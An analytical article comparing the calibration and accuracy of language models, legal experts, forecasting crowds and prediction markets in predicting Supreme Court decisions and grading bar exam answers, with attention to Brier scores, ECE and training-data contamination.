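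Language models can agree on legal questions that divide experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. People and models agreed where the marking rules were clear. Where the rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two reasonable readings, but 22 of the models came close to the majority's. A firm that measured confidence by agreement among models would have thought these questions were settled.

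### What readers take from a model's prose

A chat model normally gives no number unless someone asks, so readers have to judge from its prose how reliable the answer is.

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people judge whether a model's answers to general knowledge and academic questions are correct. Participants saw each answer with the model's explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher only about 60% of the time, while the models' internal probabilities would have been higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time.

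Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. Among answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and did more to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had little specialist knowledge of the questions, and in the multiple-choice experiments they went along with the model's answer 82% of the time. A client reading a long, fluent analysis of a lawsuit is in much the same position. A lawyer may notice mistakes that a client would miss, but the researchers didn't test experts.

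## Supreme Court forecasts by experts, crowds and models

Most of the evidence so far comes from lawyers and models forecasting different cases. The main exception is the US Supreme Court, where experts, amateurs and models have all tried to predict decisions from the same public documents. In each recent term, the Court has decided 50 to 60 argued cases, nearly always by affirming or reversing the lower court's decision. Comparing calibration requires probabilities from both people and models, but researchers have rarely asked people for theirs.

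### Experts and a simple algorithm

In the Supreme Court's 2002 term, 83 legal experts and a statistical model predicted the outcomes of the same cases before oral argument. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes the contest, which other researchers usually cite under the name of Theodore Ruger, another organiser.

The experts had far better credentials than the class-action annotators. They were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They predicted only cases in their own fields and could consult anything they liked. According to the project's page at Washington University, the plan was to assign three experts to each case and at most three cases to each expert.

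The model used only six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, the area of law, what kind of party was on each side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing had argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. It consisted of decision trees, which are chains of simple questions ending in a predicted vote, built from 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. Two cases that year about race in university admissions matched on all six facts, so the model predicted the same vote from Justice O'Connor in both, but she voted differently in each.

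The model was right in 51 of 68 cases (75%), while the experts were right in 101 of 171 predictions (59%). The model correctly predicted 67% of individual justices' votes, and the experts 68%. The experts did worst on Justice O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case.

The gap in case accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.025). But the test assumed that all 171 expert predictions were independent, although two or three experts usually predicted the same case and one surprising ruling could make several of them wrong. Martin and colleagues also compared the model with the experts' majority prediction in each case. By that count, the experts were right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and evenly split in 7, and the model's lead was no longer significant.

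The contest provides no evidence about calibration because experts could answer only "affirm" or "reverse". Martin and colleagues wanted answers they could compare directly with the model's. A follow-up survey used a five-point scale, but it asked experts to rate how important various factors had been to the prediction rather than their confidence in it. Treating every answer as 100% certain would give the experts an ECE of 41 points and the model 25, but those are just their error rates.

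Some experts may well have known when to trust their own judgment. Experts did much better than the model on technical questions about the power of courts. In one such case, all three experts correctly predicted that the justices would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. If experts were more confident about cases like this than about others, their confidence would have been informative, but nobody asked them how confident they were.

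### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which players predict each justice's vote and earn points for correct answers. Anyone can join, and players can change their predictions until the Court announces its decision. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analysed the league's predictions for the terms from 2011 to 2016, when more than 7,000 people took part.

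A simple majority of the players was right in 66.4% of cases, only slightly better than the 64.6% from always predicting reversal. The Court mostly takes cases to correct a mistake, so it reverses more often than it affirms. Over 35 terms, always predicting reversal would have been right in about 63% of cases, while the experts in 2002 were right in only 59%.

Katz and colleagues got better results by giving more weight to players with good records. They tried 277,201 ways of combining the predictions, each using only information from before the decision, and the best was right in 80.8% of cases. The average method was right in about 74%, which is a fairer estimate of what a weighted crowd can achieve because nobody could have known in advance which method would do best.

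The players gave no probabilities either. Researchers could treat the share of players who predict a reversal as the crowd's probability, but that share can be very different from the probability the players have in mind. Suppose 1,000 players all think a reversal has a 60% chance. They will all predict a reversal, since that is the best way to earn points, and the share will be 100%. If the Court reverses in 60% of such cases, the crowd will look overconfident by 40 percentage points even though every player is calibrated.

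The share of players predicting a reversal can also be too low. In 2010 Above the Law, a legal news site, published the league's forecasts for six recent cases. The shares were 37%, 38%, 43%, 45%, 50% and 64%, and the Court reversed in all six. Six cases that the league chose to discuss can't establish that its players generally underrated reversals.

The forecasting league used margins of error to show how confident its forecasts were. In an antitrust case against the National Football League, 37% of players predicted reversal, with a margin of about 11 points at the 99% confidence level, so a clear majority expected the Court to affirm. The Court reversed unanimously. The margin measures how precisely the league estimated its players' opinions, which has little to do with how likely those opinions were to be right. In three of the six cases the margin excluded an even split, and the majority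 was wrong in two of those three.

### A language model trained on the justices' votes

By contrast, there are published calibration figures for Stiglitz's Supreme Court model. Stiglitz started with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model that anyone can download. For each case, he used other language models to turn the lower court's decision, the lawyers' written arguments and the oral argument transcript into a structured summary, which covered matters such as the legal stakes and how often each justice had questioned each side.

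He then trained Llama to predict one justice's vote at a time from these summaries, using the 2010 to 2023 terms, and tested it on all 56 cases and 501 votes of the 2024 term. This is a stricter test than holding back random cases, because cases from the same term share influences, such as the political mood, that a model could learn from some cases and apply to the rest.

To turn vote forecasts into a case forecast, Stiglitz simulated each case 10,000 times and counted how often a majority voted to reverse. The simulation has to allow for justices voting together. If nine justices each have a 60% chance of voting to reverse and decide independently, the Court reverses 73% of the time. If they always vote as a bloc, it reverses 60% of the time. A model with well-calibrated vote forecasts can therefore still give badly calibrated forecasts of case outcomes.

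These were the results for the 2024 term:

| Forecaster | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 74% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned Llama without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| The 2002 algorithm, simplified and retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The differences in the last column come from very few cases. The model was right in 46 of the 56 cases, and always predicting "reverse" would have been right in 41. The two strategies disagreed only in the nine cases where the model predicted that the Court would affirm, and the model was right in seven of them. If the two strategies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

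The model's lead over the crowd is even less certain. For the 54 cases that Stiglitz breaks down by size of majority, his percentages imply that the model was right in 44 and the crowd in 42. The crowd was clearly better at predicting individual votes, but it also had more information. Stiglitz points out that players could read commentary and wait until just before the decision, while the model had to forecast as soon as the oral argument ended.

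The model did well only when it was given the oral argument. Without it, the model was right in slightly fewer cases than someone who always predicted "reverse". The 2002 experts also had to predict before oral argument, so this weaker version is the closer comparison. The algorithm that beat those experts would have done no better in 2024 than always predicting "reverse", which suggests that it won partly because of the term it was tested on.

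### Was the model well calibrated?

Stiglitz reports two measures of calibration for votes and two for cases:

| | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Brier score from always giving the base rate | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 5.8 points (ten bins) | 9 points (three bins) |
| ECE expected from chance alone | up to about 5 points | about 8 points |

The second and fourth rows are new calculations. Stiglitz compares the model's vote-level Brier score with the 0.35 that a forecaster would get by always being 100% certain of a reversal. That standard is very easy to beat because the Brier score heavily penalizes false certainty. A forecaster who gave every vote the 65% base rate would score 0.23 without reading any documents. The model still did better than base-rate forecasts, by about a quarter for votes and a fifth for cases, so its probabilities contained information beyond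 the base rate.

Stiglitz also describes the score as close to the benchmark for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable in this way, because they depend on how predictable the outcomes are. If a court reversed 90% of the time, anyone could score 0.09 by always giving a 90% chance of reversal.

The ECEs are low, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have got similar figures by chance. For votes, the ECE expected by chance is probably higher than the table suggests, because the calculation treats all 501 votes as independent, and unexpected votes tend to occur in the same cases. The case-level ECE is also compatible with moderate miscalibration. A model that was wrong by 5 points in every bin would have an expected ECE of about 9 points, and one that was wrong by 10 would have about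 12.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the model was underconfident about cases. It gave reversal an average probability of 65%, but the Court reversed in 73% of cases. That difference accounts for about 8 of the 9 points. Stiglitz also reports that the model was right every time it was at least 75% confident, which he presents as a sign of self-knowledge. In his statistical test, the probabilities were consistent with a bell curve centered on 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Such a curve implies about 14 predictions with at least 75% confidence, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect to get about two of them wrong.

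The same bell curve implies that the model's confidence in its predicted outcome averaged about 68%, while it was right 82% of the time. This underconfidence of roughly 15 points is more than twice the standard error. The three-bin ECE would mostly miss it because, with bins of equal width, the middle bin (33% to 67%) combines cautious predictions of reversal with cautious predictions of affirmance. Both kinds of prediction came true more often than the model's probabilities implied, but these errors partly cancel within a single bin.

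The model's forecasts may be better described as cautious than as well calibrated. Underconfidence is usually less dangerous than overconfidence, and temperature scaling could correct much of it. One term provides too little data to settle the question, and Stiglitz has begun posting forecasts for the 2025 term while the cases are still pending.

Stiglitz gives no Brier score or ECE for the FantasySCOTUS crowd, so none of this shows that the model was better calibrated than people. His claim that people lack accurate confidence therefore remains untested on people who forecast the Court. Katz and colleagues planned to release the league's data for the 2011 to 2016 terms, which would at least let researchers compare the share of players predicting each outcome with the results. That would measure how well calibrated the vote shares were, but it wouldn't show how sure any player was.

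### Chat models on recent terms

Blackman now runs FantasySCOTUS mostly as a novelty. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), he recalls that its best players correctly predicted up to 85% of cases and that an algorithm he built with colleagues reached about 70%. He believes AI has "completely obliterated" that work because anyone can now get a more accurate forecast from an AI agent without hours of preparation, though he gives no accuracy figures for them.

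For *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every argued case of the 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' performance. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from patterns in which justices usually vote together, and using those patterns requires no analysis of the case.

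The models also predicted too many decisions split along ideological lines, most often in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. An informal test on the previous term had a similar result. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes giving a popular AI model the written arguments for each case. The model predicted unanimous decisions in 21% of cases and six-to-three decisions in 42%. In fact, 42% were unanimous, and by Stiglitz's count only 9 of 54 ended six to three.

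A model can wrongly predict dissents and still predict the winner. If it predicts a six-to-three reversal and the Court reverses unanimously, it gets the result right but three of the nine votes wrong. If it also gave each of those three justices an 80% chance of dissenting, it was badly overconfident about them. A score based only on winners wouldn't show that overconfidence, so calibration on votes has to be tested separately. Stillwell and Harrington's abstract gives no calibration figures for votes or cases.

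People make confident mistakes about the Court too. Legalytics, a newsletter that studied 56 signed decisions from the 2025 term, describes cases in which a confident reading of the argument suggested the wrong outcome. In others, the justices' questions revealed the winner but not which justices would be in the majority.

Stiglitz also mentions a 2026 working paper by Amit Haim and colleagues, *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, which tested several general models by prompting alone. The models correctly predicted 76 to 82% of cases from the 2023 term, slightly fewer than the human crowd did. The best model was about as accurate as Stiglitz's trained model, which was tested on a different term. Stiglitz says it is unclear how prompting and training compare on calibration.

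### When a model already knows the result

The 2023 term ended in the summer of 2024, so its decisions were public well before Haim and colleagues' paper appeared. If a model's training data includes text written after a decision, it may include the opinion or news reports about it. This is called contamination, and it means the model can reproduce the result instead of forecasting it, perhaps without any sign of this in its answer. Whether contamination affected these results depends on when each model's training data ended.

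Contamination inflates accuracy, and it can also make an overconfident model look perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every prediction. In a test on old cases, it has memorized two thirds of the outcomes and gets all of those right, and it predicts the other third with 70% accuracy. It is right 90% of the time overall, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. On new cases, whose outcomes it can't have memorized, it is right 70% of the time but still assigns 90% confidence, so its ECE is 20 percentage points. Temperature scaling fitted to the old cases wouldn't help, because the model's confidence already matches its accuracy on them.

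Telling a model to ignore case outcomes in its training data is unreliable, because researchers can't easily check whether the instruction worked. Removing the parties' names may not be enough either, because the facts of a Supreme Court case are often distinctive. The safest test uses cases that the Court decided after the model's training ended and gives the model no internet access.

Stillwell and Harrington's test largely meets this standard. All four of their models were released before the 2025 term opened in October, so their original training can't have included its decisions. Stiglitz likewise tested Llama 3.1 on a term that began after the model's release in July 2024. However, he gave it summaries produced with other, more advanced language models. If any of those had learned how the 2024 cases ended, its descriptions of the legal stakes might have contained hints, though there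 is no evidence that this happened.

Researchers can also avoid contamination by publishing forecasts before the decision. The National Law Review did this for *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of phone location data. After the oral argument, its contributors gave the same documents to three commercial legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. All three predicted a reversal, two by five votes to four and the other by seven to two. The forecasts did not include a probability for the outcome, so their calibration can't be assessed. The predicted vote split is not a substitute, because a forecaster can be almost certain of a five-to-four decision.

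### The SCOTUSbot challenge

For the 2025 term, people and a model were supposed to forecast the same pending cases in public. The model was SCOTUSbot, an AI tool built by The Economist. According to the magazine's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*, SCOTUSbot creates a "digital twin" of each justice from the justice's votes, speeches and writings, and uses the twins to predict decisions. Good Judgment Open's 2025-26 "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge invited the public to try to beat it. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open give probabilities, so the site is better suited to measuring calibration than FantasySCOTUS.

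The challenge also fixed the question in advance. For *Trump v. Barbara* (2025), Good Judgment Open asked whether the Court would rule that the president's order restricting birthright citizenship complied with both the Constitution and a particular federal law. The question covered children whose mothers were in the country unlawfully and whose fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. A question this precise leaves little room for argument about who was right, unlike the litigators' forecasts about goals they had chosen themselves.

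The challenge closed on 1 July 2026, but the organisers don't appear to have published a comparison of the scores. The bot was right about at least one important case. The Economist reported before the decision that the bot had predicted the administration would lose the citizenship case by five to four or six to three, and the administration did lose, as Robin notes in *How to read the Supreme Court*. But most of the scholars The Economist described also rejected the administration's argument, so the prediction wasn't especially difficult. The bot also gave a range of vote counts, which can't be scored against a person's forecast of 80% or 90%.

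Even if the challenge's scores were available, they would cover only several of the term's most consequential cases. Stillwell and Harrington found that chat models overpredicted division most in politically prominent cases, so a model's record on such cases might be a poor guide to the rest of the Court's work. The sample is also small, a criticism that *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) makes of an earlier contest on general topics, in which a group of language models rivalled human forecasters on only 30 questions.

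### One market forecast and one ruling

Prediction markets are another source of human probability estimates. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 25 cents implies a chance of about 25%. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, traders bet more than $10 million on whether the Supreme Court would uphold the president's worldwide tariffs.

On Polymarket, one of the two largest markets, the president's chances were between about 40% and 50% in September and October 2025. They fell sharply during the oral argument on 5 November and settled near 25%. On a smaller market, they were still moving in December, when they went from 35% to 23% and back up to 25% within one week (Torres 2025, in *Forecast*). The Court ruled against the tariffs in February 2026.

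It is tempting to conclude that the market was well calibrated, but one ruling can't establish that. The squared errors that go into the Brier score show why:

| Forecast | Chance that the tariffs survive | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary pundit who is nearly certain | 5% | 0.003 |
| The most confident experts in October | 20% | 0.04 |
| Market after the oral argument | 25% | 0.06 |
| Market in September and October | about 45% | 0.20 |
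| Usual rate of reversal | 65% | 0.42 |

The experts' figure comes from an October 2025 Fortune report that trade and legal experts saw up to 80% odds of a ruling against the tariffs. That was closer to the outcome than the market's price at the time, but "up to" means that others were less sure, and headline writers tend to choose the boldest estimate. The pundit scored best, but someone who gives a 5% chance to every case like this could still be badly overconfident, and a single ruling in the right direction can't show whether they are.

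The forecaster in the last row gives every appeal a 65% chance of reversal. That is close to perfectly calibrated over many terms, but it has by far the worst score here. Three lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs (Fortune, 2025), so the president needed a reversal, and this forecaster gave him a 65% chance of getting one.

The market's many prices don't amount to many tests, either, because they were all forecasts of the same ruling. Researchers comparing a market with a model also have to choose which price to use. A price from October would be a fair match for a model that had read only the written arguments, and a price from December for one that had also read the transcript of the oral argument.

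Market prices combine the judgments of traders who may or may not be lawyers, so even a long record of accurate prices wouldn't show that individual lawyers are well calibrated. Building such a record would also take years. If events priced at 25% really happened 15% of the time, researchers would need roughly 150 of them to have a good chance of detecting the error. The Supreme Court takes almost three terms to decide that many cases, and only a few of them would be priced near 25%.
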